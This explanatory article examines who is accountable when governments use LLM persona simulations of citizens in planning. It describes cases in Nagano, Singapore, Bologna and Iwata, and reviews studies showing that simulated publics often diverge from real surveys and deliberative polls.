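# Who is accountable when AI simulations of citizens inform government plans

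## What it means for a simulated public to inform a government plan

A simulated public is a set of AI personas whose answers someone treats as those of a population. Each persona is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, told to answer as someone with a given profile. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) names two uses for the technique, testing questionnaires and anticipating how people will react to a message. Singapore's government technology agency has already built a tool for the second use, Echo, to help public officers find blind spots in a message before it goes out (GovTech Singapore, *Before It Goes Public*, 2026). The stakes are higher when officials use a simulated public to prepare a plan, such as a budget, a zoning reform or a new charge, because a plan binds people and somebody has to answer for it.

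In an invented example, a city is weighing a daily charge for driving into its centre. The transport department pays a supplier to put the proposal to 2,000 personas that resemble the city's adults, and the supplier reports that 62% are in favour. An analyst puts the figure on the first page of a briefing. The director of transport reads the briefing and signs the plan before anyone has consulted any residents.

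Formally, the director made this decision. The simulation was decision support, software whose output informs a person's decision, and she was the human in the loop, the person who must review or approve that output before it takes effect. But much of the plan's content was settled before she received the briefing.

When the transport department commissioned the simulation, somebody there chose to test one price instead of three, and decided whether to mention that the money would go to buses and whether to show low-paid shift workers' answers separately. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, observe that such choices are largely invisible by the time a simulation's output enters a rulemaking or legislative process. They want the official record to name who made each choice, who commissioned the work and who validated it (checked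 it against what real people said or did), and to state what the model cannot capture. The supplier also makes choices, beginning with which language model to use. According to Luo and his co-authors, many commercial products of this kind run on proprietary personas that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Where the personas come from

Suppliers can build profiles from demographic statistics, survey records or interviews. The source determines how much of a persona's opinion rests on anything a real person said.

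Building personas from demographic data is the cheapest approach. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how the chip company made a public collection of about 53 million personas for seven countries. For each persona, a program draws scores on five personality traits from a bell curve and turns each score into a phrase, such as a preference for routine. A statistical model fitted to census tables, administrative records and public surveys supplies age, education, occupation, marital status and place of residence. It draws these together so that, for example, a persona's occupation is plausible for its age. A language model then writes a cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies to fit the record, and another language model call condenses everything into nine short portraits. Seven cover work, money, health, sport, the arts, travel and food, and two are general.

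None of the nine portraits is about politics, let alone road charges. If the city's supplier used profiles like these, census data would determine how many personas are retired or live in the suburbs, but the language model would generate every opinion.

A profile built from survey records contains attitudes that a real person reported. A German study resembles the example of the invented road charge. Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026), in *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, surveyed adults about phasing out new combustion-engine cars and turned 514 of them into personas. Each persona had 57 attributes, including party preference, driving habits, experience with fuels and concern about the climate, and started from the answer its real counterpart had given. The researchers then ran the personas through 16 simulated quarters. In each quarter, they gave every persona the current level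 of support in its federal state and in the country, and asked it to answer again.

Interviews provide the most detailed material for simulating a person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on everything from their life stories to their views on current issues. To simulate a participant, they put the interview transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, in the model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. A persona built from one real person's data and meant to answer as that person would is called a personal digital twin. Twins predicted people's survey answers better than demographic profiles did, but they are expensive. A city that interviews a resident for two hours could ask about the road charge directly,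 so a twin is worth the expense only for later questions that nobody thought of at the time.

### From question to percentage

A silicon sample is the set of answers that personas generate in place of human respondents. The method goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2022), which proposed using language models as proxies for specific human sub-populations in social science.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Korean university KAIST, shows one way to ask a simulated public about policy. It used 640 Korean personas from NVIDIA's collection, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona chose between two positions on a policy, written as plain sentences and shown in random order, and the result was the share that chose one position over the other. The researchers left out a neutral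 option because they wanted to study the choice between the two positions. That was sensible for their purpose, but a city that copied the format would not learn how many residents have no view on a road charge.

The level of detail in the profile can alone change the result substantially. On one question about climate technology, 12% of the KAIST personas chose the first position when the model had their full written profiles, compared with 76% when it had only their sex, age, education and region. Phrasing matters too. Torkayesh and colleagues wrote their prompts in German and in English, and summarised the respondents' profiles in both a climate-minded and a neutral style. With the climate-minded summary, one persona prompted in English gave the car phase-out the highest support, 6 on a six-point scale, in every round. With the neutral summary, its support dropped from 6 to 4 in the third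 round and stayed there.

The usual way to get an overall result is to call the model once per persona and pool the answers. This assumes that each call works like a draw from the answers that people with that profile would give. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this assumption, mostly on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They asked the same persona the same question 50 times, and for 57% of persona-question pairs, the answer never changed.

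Some invented arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose 62% of the city's adults live near the centre and 55% of them favour the charge, while 38% live in the suburbs and 20% of them favour it. Real support is then

0.62 × 0.55 + 0.38 × 0.20 ≈ 0.42,

or 42%. Now suppose the model gives every persona the most common answer for its area. All the central personas say yes, all the suburban ones say no, and the supplier reports 62%. Each single answer was a reasonable guess, and the total has turned a minority into a majority.

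Jang, Kim and Lee also asked the model to describe, in one call, how the whole population would split. On 100 questions from American surveys, this cut the error by more than half, from 0.46 for the pooled personas to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the real answers and 1 is no overlap. Simulating 2,000 respondents may therefore be the worse way to get at what the model has learned about public opinion, even though it looks more like a poll.

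The briefing will probably leave out most of this. The analyst has a page to fill and may write "62% support" because "62% of personas, given this wording and these profiles" is clumsy. If those details are left out, the director can't question them.

### How it differs from a poll, a consultation and a traffic model

Cities have long used scenario simulations, which project how a region or system may develop under different policies. For the road charge, a scenario simulation would estimate traffic, air quality and revenue at several prices, but not residents' opinions. The city might well commission a simulation of public opinion too and print the results side by side, "15% fewer cars" next to "62% in favour", although the two figures rest on quite different evidence.

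An opinion poll and a silicon sample produce the same sort of number, so the two are easy to confuse. If the city had polled 2,000 randomly chosen adults, the 62% would have a margin of error of about two points either way, because every adult would have had a known chance of selection. Verian, a research firm that surveys real people, argues that a model's answers have no comparable link to a population. It also points out that with enough synthetic respondents, any difference becomes statistically significant. Verian has a commercial interest here, but the statistical point still holds. Asking 20,000 personas instead of 2,000 would shrink the calculated margin without adding any information about the city. Many people refuse to take part in real polls, but the answers that polls do collect come from residents.

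People outside a survey's sample can respond to a consultation, and they can raise points the questionnaire left out. A delivery firm can write in about its vans, and a resident can object to charging for roads at all. Where the law requires a consultation, the city must seek such views and consider them before it decides. Respondents select themselves, so a consultation is a poor way to measure how many people support the charge, but it is a much better way to find problems with it.

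AI can also sort or summarise thousands of real responses to a consultation. This differs from simulation, even if the same language model does both. A resident whose objection is missing from the summary can produce the letter she sent, but no such letter exists for a persona built from census data.

The KAIST researchers suggest using personas more modestly, to bring up arguments and perspectives without claiming how many people hold them. The invented city could have used its 2,000 personas to list likely objections before asking residents about them, in which case the 62% figure would not have mattered.

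### Accountability and legitimacy

Whether anyone is accountable for the plan depends on how accountability is defined. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. They need not follow, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. The later chapter *An Interactionist View of Accountability* keeps the same sequence of explanation, debate and consequence.

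In the invented city, the director is an actor and the elected council is a forum. She would give her account by explaining why she relied on the 62%, and the council could reject the plan or press for her removal. The language model cannot be the actor in her place because it has no post or reputation to lose. The roles of the supplier and the analyst are less clear, and Luo and colleagues expect developer, commissioner and policymaker to blame one another when something goes wrong.

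Bovens's definition is deliberately narrow and excludes some things that cities call accountability. Posting the supplier's report online is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Inviting comments on a draft is participation, which informs a decision before it is made, whereas accountability concerns what somebody has already done. Similarly, a director who acts as the human in the loop by checking the simulation before signing exercises control over it, but she is accountable only if somebody can later make her defend her signature.

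Legitimacy is a broader idea. It is the quality that gives the people bound by a decision a reason to accept it, though in surveys the word often means whether they do accept it. Political scientists commonly look for it in three places:

- Input legitimacy depends on who was heard: how far citizens took part, and how far the government responded to them.
- Throughput legitimacy depends on how the process ran, including whether it was open and whether the people running it were accountable.
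- Output legitimacy depends on what the policy achieved.

Throughput, the middle term, is the newest of the three. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) argued that scholars of the EU had concentrated on participation and results and neglected the process that connects them. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, add that the three are not interchangeable. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for thin participation, or that citizens' approval can excuse poor results. A good process cannot replace either participation or results, though a bad one can discredit both. If the road charge reduces traffic, it may win over residents whom nobody asked, but meticulous records of the simulation would not win them over on their own.

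Verian maintains that policy based on synthetic samples damages all three kinds of legitimacy at once. The claim is weakest for output legitimacy, because there it assumes that the simulation is biased. A city could use a simulation to learn early about problems for, say, nurses on night shifts, and so produce a better plan. The objection about input legitimacy applies even if the simulation is accurate. eWEEK's trade-press article *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) argues that legitimacy often comes from hearing the people a decision affects most, which a representative set of predictions does not do. Advocates of simulation can fairly reply that input legitimacy also includes responsiveness, and that a city that checks its plan against predicted opinion is at least trying to respond.

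### Why a plan differs from a decision about one person

Suppose the same city used software to refuse a resident a parking permit. That would be an automated decision, meaning one made wholly or partly by software, usually about one person's rights or benefits. The resident would get a letter from a named office, and she could dispute its facts and probably appeal.

The road-charge plan affects commuters, shopkeepers, bus passengers and people with asthma to different degrees. Whether less pollution justifies charging a cleaner who drives in at five in the morning is partly a political question. Even a perfectly accurate simulation of what residents think about that trade-off would not settle it. Luo and colleagues worry that a simulation makes such questions look technical, and so moves authority from accountable policymakers to modelling teams and whoever commissions them.

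The computing researchers also see a legal gap in the United States, where the rules that protect groups against discriminatory policies require a traceable decision by an identifiable actor. They argue that people who trace a burden back to a simulation with undisclosed design choices may find nothing they can contest. Their short workshop paper does not survey the case law, and courts can and do review plans. But the argument does identify a difficulty an individual would face. Once the charge is running, a driver who gets a penalty notice can appeal. The tribunal will ask whether she entered the zone and whether she paid, and the 62% figure will probably never come up.

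## Where governments use simulations, and who decides afterwards

The real public bodies that have described their work have been more cautious than the invented city. The simulation that got furthest into a real plan, in the Japanese prefecture of Nagano, projected things like population and tourism and did not simulate opinions. Singapore's Echo uses personas, but its makers want officers to turn the answers into questions for real focus groups. Bologna did not plan to launch its system until December 2026. Two other examples, the simulated neighbours of a data centre and a simulated graduation crowd, come from university researchers.

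Nearly all of these accounts come from people who built, bought or sold the system. Hardly anyone writes up a simulation that officials ignored, so the cases can't show how often simulations help. They also can't show what officials would have decided without a simulation.

### Japan's scenario simulations

In September 2017, Yoshinori Hiroi and colleagues at Kyoto University used software from the university's joint laboratory with the manufacturer Hitachi to propose policies for a sustainable Japan (Japan for Sustainability, 2017). The software simulated the country as 149 linked indicators, including economic output, the birth rate, unemployment and healthy lifespan. In *Policy Proposal AI Aiming at a Sustainable Future*, the Hitachi researcher Mine divides the work into three stages and assigns the first and last to people.

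Experts began with a workshop, where they listed the indicators, merged those that overlapped and drew 333 cause-and-effect arrows between them. Each arrow had a strength, a time lag and a measure of how uncertain both were.

The software then drew random values within those uncertainties and ran the model from 2018 to 2052, which gave about 20,000 different futures. It grouped similar futures and picked out 23 typical ones. Next it ran the simulation backwards to find when the futures diverged, and made small changes at each of those points to test which indicators altered the odds.

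In the last stage, experts compared the typical futures on eight indicators, including population, public finance, inequality and happiness. They concluded that Japan had eight to ten years to choose between concentrating in cities and spreading out across its regions. If it chose to spread out, it would have to maintain supporting policies for 17 to 20 years.

This scenario simulation projects futures, not opinions, and happiness is one of its 149 variables. The software can list possible futures "without omissions or bias", as Mine writes, only within the model that people gave it. If the workshop forgot a cause, it is missing from all 20,000 runs.

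#### Nagano's first attempt

Nagano Prefecture was the first local government to try the method. Its flow chart marks each stage as done by people or by AI (Nagano Prefecture, 2019). Prefectural staff and company employees took keywords from documents such as the prefecture's existing five-year plan and turned them into 283 indicators with 676 links.

The prefecture also published a sample of the link strengths, so it is possible to follow one chain by hand. When the population grows by 1%, household and similar waste grows by 1% six months later. Each 1% of extra waste adds 0.5% to the burden on the environment after three months. Each 1% of that burden takes 1% off "rich nature" after a year, and each 1% of rich nature is worth 0.25% of tourist numbers two months after that. Along this path, the effect of 1% more people on tourism is

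1% × 1 × 0.5 × (−1) × 0.25 = −0.125%,

or about one tourist in 800 fewer, 23 months later.

It is hard to say what 1% of "rich nature" would be. The modellers were also unsure, and allowed a spread of 0.3 around the last link, more than its strength of 0.25. Looking back on the model, Nagano Prefecture (2022) classed 140 of the 283 indicators as abstract things that numbers could not express. It also said that people had set most of the link strengths by hand, using statistics as a guide where possible.

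The software again ran the model 20,000 times, this time up to 2040, and the results fell into six groups. People then graded the groups in eight areas and preferred one that did well on industry, tourism, population, health and learning. Of the other five groups, three had better grades for the environment and three had better grades for public finance, which the project graded only "for reference". The preference may well have been sensible, but it was a value judgement, and a panel that cared more about the environment could have preferred a different group.

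Anyone who wanted to question it at least knew whom to contact, because the release named the head of the prefecture's policy division and the official in charge, and gave a telephone number.

#### From simulation to plan

The 2019 work was a research project. Three years later, the prefecture commissioned a second simulation as basic material for the council advising on its next five-year plan. Hitachi Consulting did the work with the prefecture, and Hiroi advised.

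This model had 215 indicators, all measurable, and 529 links between them. Workshop participants still decided which indicators affected which. To set the strength of the links, the modellers collected up to 22 years of data and used regression, which estimates how much one series moves when another does, or reasoned from past figures. They also kept changes in the number of children, working-age adults and older people within 30% of the national projections. The prefecture said all this made the model more objective, and it did. But a regression on two series can't show whether one drove the other or both simply rose over the same years, so the causal claims still depended on the participants' judgment.

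The second simulation produced seven groups of futures, graded in 12 fields. According to the prefecture's summary, humans choose the desirable group. The choice was easy because one group scored at least as well as every other in all 12 fields. The futures first diverged in 2029, and the most influential indicator at that point was the number of places at local universities. The simulation did not determine what the prefecture should give up to pay for more places.

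That kind of question belonged to the planning process. According to the prefecture's minutes (2022), the governor had asked the council in November 2021 for advice on the plan's basic approach. The minutes of the council's 75-minute meeting on 25 April 2022 list 12 of its 15 members as present, Hiroi as guest speaker, and the simulation slides among the papers.

As well as using the simulation, Nagano Prefecture officials had exchanged views with young people living elsewhere, local students and older residents by late August, according to the minutes of that month's session. The prefecture also published a table of opinions from meetings held for the plan. One participant complained that few of the prefecture's high schools took pupils from other parts of Japan, a subject that none of the 215 indicators covers.

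The finished plan, *Shiawase Shinshu Sozo Plan 3.0* (2023), followed in March 2023 with 128 targets. Officials could draw on the simulation, the council's advice and residents' views, and an outsider would struggle to tell which of them influenced any one target. Still, Nagano is the clearest case here of a government using a simulation in planning. It documented the model, presented it to a public council and spoke to residents.

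#### Hitachi's service for other municipalities

On 28 May 2026 Hitachi began offering the method to municipalities as a regular service. Washinmura's *Hitachi Supports Municipal Policy Planning with AI and Future Scenario Simulation Technology* (2026), a repost of the company's press release, describes a model built from a town's own indicators, the results of its past policies, and surveys of its residents and employees. About 20,000 runs then show how the town might change if it gave priority to, say, child-rearing or industry. Hitachi reports more than 20 past uses, but some were by energy and manufacturing organisations. In its own announcement (2026), the company names one city, Iki in Nagasaki Prefecture, which it says used the simulation to confirm and review the direction of its policies.

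The residents' surveys shift the tool's emphasis towards subjective data. In its presentation of the tool (2021), Hitachi Consulting described the inputs as mainly objective data, along with the hopes of policy staff, and reported that work on subjective data was under way. Real residents' answers can now enter the model, but only as data about the town.

Hitachi's role in the stages carried out by people matters more for accountability. Its staff run workshops in which municipal employees choose indicators, build the model and interpret the results, and partner companies help to build consensus inside the organisation. A small town without analysts may need all this help. But if a resident later asks who decided that the town's future depended on industry rather than childcare, it is not enough to say that people decided rather than the AI when some of those people worked for the supplier.

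### Personas in Singapore and Iwata

Echo is closer to the invented city because it simulates people's reactions. A public officer pastes in a draft announcement, with any pictures, and personas with different Singaporean profiles respond to it. GovTech Singapore built the personas from transcripts of real focus groups so that the responses would be based on opinions Singaporeans had expressed rather than on a model's stereotypes.

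To show what can go wrong, the agency cites a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home during the pandemic. It showed women cleaning, teaching and minding children while the only man sat on a sofa, and the government withdrew it within days. Focus groups can catch such mistakes, but organising them and analysing the results can take months, and agencies often don't learn from each other's findings. Echo lets officers try out drafts while they are still writing them and draw on past focus groups.

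GovTech tested the tool on a sample Budget announcement. In it, the government would add 2 billion Singapore dollars over three years to a scheme that shares the cost of pay rises for workers earning up to 3,000 dollars a month. A persona of a small-business owner objected to costs, regulation and staffing, much as employers had in earlier focus groups. Another persona, which GovTech calls the "critical intellectual", asked what would be different after the three years of support.

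An officer can deal with the first objection by explaining more clearly what employers will receive and when. The second is about the policy itself, and GovTech suggests that officers may need to escalate such a point internally or take it to a focus group. The individual officer decides whether to do so. If she only rewrites a sentence, the minister may never hear about the objection.

GovTech's rule is that personas produce "hypotheses, not conclusions". It considers treating a simulated reaction as evidence of public opinion a misuse of the tool, which is meant to sharpen focus groups rather than reduce conversations with the public. The rule suits the evidence, because transcripts can show what employers worried about last time, but the model has to extrapolate to a subsidy that nobody in those groups had heard of. The test also used a sample announcement, so it shows what sort of comments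 the personas make, but not whether they improved a real message.

The Japanese city of Iwata has simulated its mayor rather than its citizens. PR Times' *SDT and Iwata City Co-Develop 'AI Iwata Mayor Bot'* (2026), a supplier's press release, describes a chatbot that imitates the voice and thinking of Mayor Hiroaki Kusachi. The bot draws on his essays and is meant to help city staff make decisions and plan policy. It could save a junior official from spending a week on a proposal that the mayor would reject at once. But if staff shape a plan around the bot's answers, the mayor may have to defend a preference that he never expressed.

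### Bologna's city model

Bologna and Gifu City, Japan, both start from things that real people have said. PR Times' *PoliPoli Gov (AI β version)* (2026) announced a trial in Gifu of AI for collecting and analysing residents' opinions. Bologna's "civic digital twin" is a replica of the city, not a personal digital twin. GovInsider's *Civic digital twin?* reports that the municipality began research and development in September 2023 and expected to launch the system in December 2026.

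A digital twin of a city usually combines data on traffic, energy, weather and public services. Bologna is adding to its twin social statistics from national authorities, surveys of how residents live, and material from its neighbourhood labs, where residents design solutions to local problems together. The city has run these labs for years, but they tended to produce long reports that policymakers found hard to use. The twin is meant to turn the discussions into structured data for planning scenarios and show officials where residents agree and disagree.

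An official who won't read a 90-page report may well look at a map of disagreements, but somebody has to decide how to code each remark on it. A resident might say that she avoids an underpass after dark, and the coder could file that under lighting, policing or transport. That choice influences which department hears about it. If the city keeps a record of the original discussion, she can at least check what became of her comment.

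The municipality's technical staff run the project, so, according to GovInsider, elections don't change who manages it. That protects a slow project from political cycles. It also means voters can't replace the managers directly, so the elected council would have to question them if the model led to a bad plan.

GovInsider's account relies on the city's innovation manager and the director of a research centre that is helping to build the twin. When interviewed, they expected test runs in the neighbourhood labs to begin around September. They describe a design, and there is no planning decision yet to judge it by.

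### Simulated neighbours for a data centre

Public hearings on data centres often come after a developer has made major commitments. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (Wu, Han and Ren, 2025) proposed polling virtual residents earlier. The study examined a hypothetical project, and no county government took part.

The researchers, from the University of California, Riverside, chose two American counties that already have large data centres: Taylor County in Texas and Loudoun County in Virginia. They took separate totals for age, income, housing and other characteristics from census tables, then used a standard procedure to build a single population, adjusting the mix of characteristics until it matched every total. They gave each of the 1,000 personas per county a profile, facts about the county and a description of a 100-megawatt data centre, and each persona answered 13 questions.

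With OpenAI's GPT-5, 44% of the Taylor personas supported the project, 2% opposed it and the rest were neutral. Among the Loudoun personas, 10% supported it and 15% opposed it. Wu and his co-authors suggest that such differences could help developers choose sites.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of county. GPT-5's Taylor personas mostly expected mixed economic effects, and 20% expected positive ones. When the researchers gave the same task to Qwen-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, 91% of the personas expected positive effects. 40% of GPT-5's personas distrusted the government's ability to regulate the project, compared with almost none of Qwen-Max's. A planner who ran only one of the models could not notice these differences.

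Wu and colleagues checked their results against a national poll by Heatmap News, in which 44% of voters would support a data centre and 42% would oppose one. They warn that the figures aren't comparable, because the poll covered the whole country and offered no neutral answer. They also report that real voters and personas had similar concerns, above all water and electricity. But the prompt had already described the project's energy use and environmental effects, which weakens this evidence.

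The researchers had also planned a better check, a small local survey to measure how far the personas' answers typically were from real people's. They could then have put a margin of that size around each new result. They lacked the money for the survey, whereas a full run of the simulation cost about $36.

The paper acknowledges that synthetic opinions may not replace the voices of the community. It aims to start public discussion sooner, and a developer could use the method that way by bringing a plan for the water supply to the first meeting. A developer could also use it, before residents have heard of the project, to find the county least likely to object. The residents would then have no opportunity to dispute how the personas had represented them.

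### A simulation that changed procedures

The most detailed account of officials using simulated people is about a university's emergency preparedness team. Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked with the team for about 16 months. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, they call the team "policymakers", though it belongs to a campus rather than a government.

The team's first simulation had 100 artificial students reacting online to news of a lockdown. The team cared about misinformation but didn't trust the results, because much of the real conversation in an emergency takes place in private channels, so nobody could compare it with the simulation. They then switched to simulating the crowd leaving the stadium after graduation, which they watch every year.

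The early versions were useful partly because their errors prompted preparedness specialists to point out what was missing. One saw that all the simulated students moved at the same speed and asked about people with disabilities. Another pointed out that students would look for their families, whose role had not come up in months of interviews. At the real ceremony in May 2025, the researchers found that relatives and friends made up more than half of the crowd and that the worst congestion formed near their seats.

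The final version had about 13,000 simulated people. A language model chose each one's destination and messages, and a program with fixed rules moved them through the stadium. An ordinary exit took about 20 minutes in the simulation, as it does in reality, and after that the team was willing to simulate storms and bomb threats.

Staff had already used recordings of an earlier version of the simulation to train volunteer coordinators before the 2025 ceremony. In August they compared ways to get 80% of the crowd out sooner. Repositioning the coordinators, one of the first ideas they considered, made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23% in a simulated storm. One specialist suggested a gate behind the stage, but it did worse than the northwest exit, and the team dropped it.

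The team adopted new guidance for coordinators and separate procedures for different types of emergency, and sent the proposed exit for a feasibility review. It recorded these outcomes in an official after-action report, so a later inquiry could find out what the simulation had contributed and who had acted on it.

Li and colleagues think simulations are most likely to be worth the effort when officials can observe a recurring baseline, have the power to change something, and can discuss the outcome in practical terms. They describe how trust in the simulation spread from the routine exit to the emergencies. Some of that trust went beyond the evidence, since a match with a calm crowd is little evidence of how people would behave if they believed there was a bomb nearby. They acknowledge that they never observed a real threat and did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

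One official also corrected their vocabulary, saying that the team had changed its processes but not its policy, which was still to protect life and property. Everyone in the stadium wants to get out alive, so the simulation only had to compare routes to an agreed goal. But people disagree about whether to have a road charge at all, and a city introducing its first one has no yearly rehearsal to compare with its personas. The nearest substitute is to ask the personas questions that real people have already answered.

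## Tests of simulated publics against real ones

How closely AI personas' answers match real people's varies widely with the question. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, simulated Americans' answers on whether they approve of Donald Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly, and came within about 2 points of real surveys. On eight Korean policy questions, six recent models missed by 23 to 31 points on average. A question about a city's first road charge is more like the Korean ones, because a model's training data will contain few, if any, polls of the city's residents on the subject.

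### What counts as a match

The simplest measure is the average gap, in percentage points, between estimates and the true figures. Pew Research Center (2023) explains it with the 2020 American election, in which Donald Trump won 47% of the vote. A survey that put him at 42% would have an error of −5 points and an absolute error of 5. Averaging absolute errors prevents an error of +5 on one question from cancelling an error of −5 on another.

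A simulation can get a total right by luck, so researchers also check whether it gets the direction of differences between groups right. If suburban residents are more hostile to the charge than central ones, the suburban personas should also be more hostile than the central ones. Random guessing would get about half of these comparisons right.

Another check is the spread of answers within a group. People of the same age and education who live in the same suburb still disagree, and a good simulation should reproduce that.

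Researchers can test a personal digital twin by measuring how often it gives the same answer as the person it imitates. People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers often divide this rate by the rate at which people do. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins matched 72% of the answers that their makers had held back, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

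A simulation can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the invented city, 55% of central residents and 20% of suburban ones favoured the charge, and every persona gave the most common answer for its area. Those personas would agree with 55% of the central residents and 80% of the suburban ones:

0.62 × 0.55 + 0.38 × 0.80 ≈ 0.65.

So the simulated answers would match those of 65% of individuals and correctly show that the centre was more favourable. But the supplier's total of 62% would still be 20 points too high, and everyone within each area would appear to agree.

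*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, by the research organisation the Collective Intelligence Project, describes a test of how well a model predicts the spread of a group's answers. A tester gives the model the group's profile, such as American women aged 18 to 25 who live in cities, and the group's real answers to some earlier questions. The model then predicts what percentage of the group will choose each option on a new question. The tester compares the prediction with the group's real answers, and repeats this for other groups to see whether the model does equally well for all of them.

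A city that already surveys its residents could run this test on its own data, but it would have to choose a pass mark because, as eWEEK points out, institutions have no shared standard for "representative enough". An error of 5 points hardly matters to an official who only wants ideas for a questionnaire, but it matters a great deal to one who is about to tell the council that 52% of residents are in favour.

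### Early results

The first results were encouraging. Argyle and colleagues (2023), who proposed silicon samples in *Out of One, Many*, described thousands of real American survey respondents to a language model and asked it how each had voted. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the model's answers matched the respondents' actual votes 90% of the time. But an American's vote is unusually easy to predict from party loyalty and a few other facts.

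Gudiño and colleagues (2024) tested predictions of policy preferences instead of votes. They fine-tuned language models on Brazilians' choices between proposals from the two main presidential candidates of 2022. The models predicted a person's other choices better than assuming that people always back proposals from their own side's candidate. Adding the models' predictions to a sample of real answers also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone. The method needed real answers to start from, so the models filled gaps in the survey rather than replacing it.

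In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT personas how they felt about various social and political groups. According to Verasight's summary, the personas' answers varied far less than real people's, and the same prompt gave different results over three months.

Many early tests also favoured the models because researchers asked about elections and surveys that had already happened. A model trained on news articles may simply have learned the results.

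### Korean personas and eight policies

Jang and colleagues at KAIST compared their 640 Korean personas with two national surveys, one on the environment with 3,008 respondents and one on the low birth rate with 2,800. The questions contrasted two reasonable policies, such as stronger penalties for environmental harm and voluntary efforts by citizens and firms.

Nearly all the personas simulated with OpenAI's GPT-6-sol wanted the government to promote flexible work for parents rather than raise the cap on parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents. On how to support marriage and childbirth, 11% of the personas preferred tax benefits to cash, while 56% of real respondents did. The average gap over the eight questions was 31 points. For the other five models, including ones from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the average gap ranged from 23 to 31 points.

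Real opinion on these questions was fairly evenly divided, so someone who knew nothing about Korea and guessed 50% every time would have missed by about 9 points.

The personas were no better at reproducing differences between groups. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between groups, such as men and women or married and single people. GPT-6-sol's personas got the direction of the difference right in 49 of them and wrong in 51, and showed no difference in the other 10. The other models' personas got between 29 and 51 right. Some of the real differences were small enough to be due to chance, but even where the real groups differed by more than 5 points, GPT-6-sol's personas reversed the difference 19 times and matched it 14 times.

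Forcing a choice between two positions may be an odd way to ask, so the researchers repeated the test with the original questionnaires, which had five to nine options for most questions. The average gap was again 31 points. The original format also let them measure how much answers varied. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two GPT-6-sol personas.

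Adding detail beyond basic demographics didn't help either. Telling the model each persona's sex, age, education and region reduced the average gap from 41 points to 30, but it was 31 with the full written portrait added.

The models may have been less accurate because Jang and colleagues ran them with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a different simulation, Morris and colleagues found that asking the model to reason through a persona's background before answering cut the average error from 8.0 to 6.7 points. An improvement of that size would still leave most of a 31-point gap.

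### Changing sides without a discussion

A city might still hope to learn how opinion would shift after residents discussed the charge, even if it gave up on measuring their first reactions. Jang and colleagues tested this by having six personas, three on each side of a policy, discuss it for three rounds. Each persona's prompt contained everything the others had written so far.

The discussions looked convincing. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's personas changed sides. In ratings by two other language models, the exchanges were respectful, and the personas responded to one another's points more often as the rounds went on.

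The researchers then ran the same personas in isolation, so that each prompt contained only the persona's own earlier statements. The rooms ended with nearly the same split as after discussion. Across the six models, 41% to 50% of personas changed sides in discussion and 39% to 44% changed alone. In five of the models, any difference in the average final split was smaller than half a persona per room. Discussion did affect some individual rooms, mostly on the question that divided the personas most evenly.

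A one-line reminder of the persona's starting position had a far bigger effect. With GPT-6-sol, about half the personas changed sides without the reminder and almost none did with it. A supplier could therefore make a simulated public look open-minded or stubborn by leaving out or adding one sentence, and an official would have to read the prompts to find out whether it was there.

The transcripts would not help her, because the isolated monologues scored at least as well as the discussions on justification, respect and concern for the common good.

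### The Shin-Kori reactors

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they receive information and discuss the issue. In 2017 South Korea held one on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Of the panel members who chose a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session together. The panel recommended finishing the reactors.

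Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from real records of the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each profile gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their answer on the reactors. The personas answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then discussed the reactors in groups of six.

| Share wanting to resume, among those choosing a side (%) | Before information | After reading | After discussion |
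|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, but the real panel recommended the opposite. Any of the simulations would have misled a minister who trusted it.

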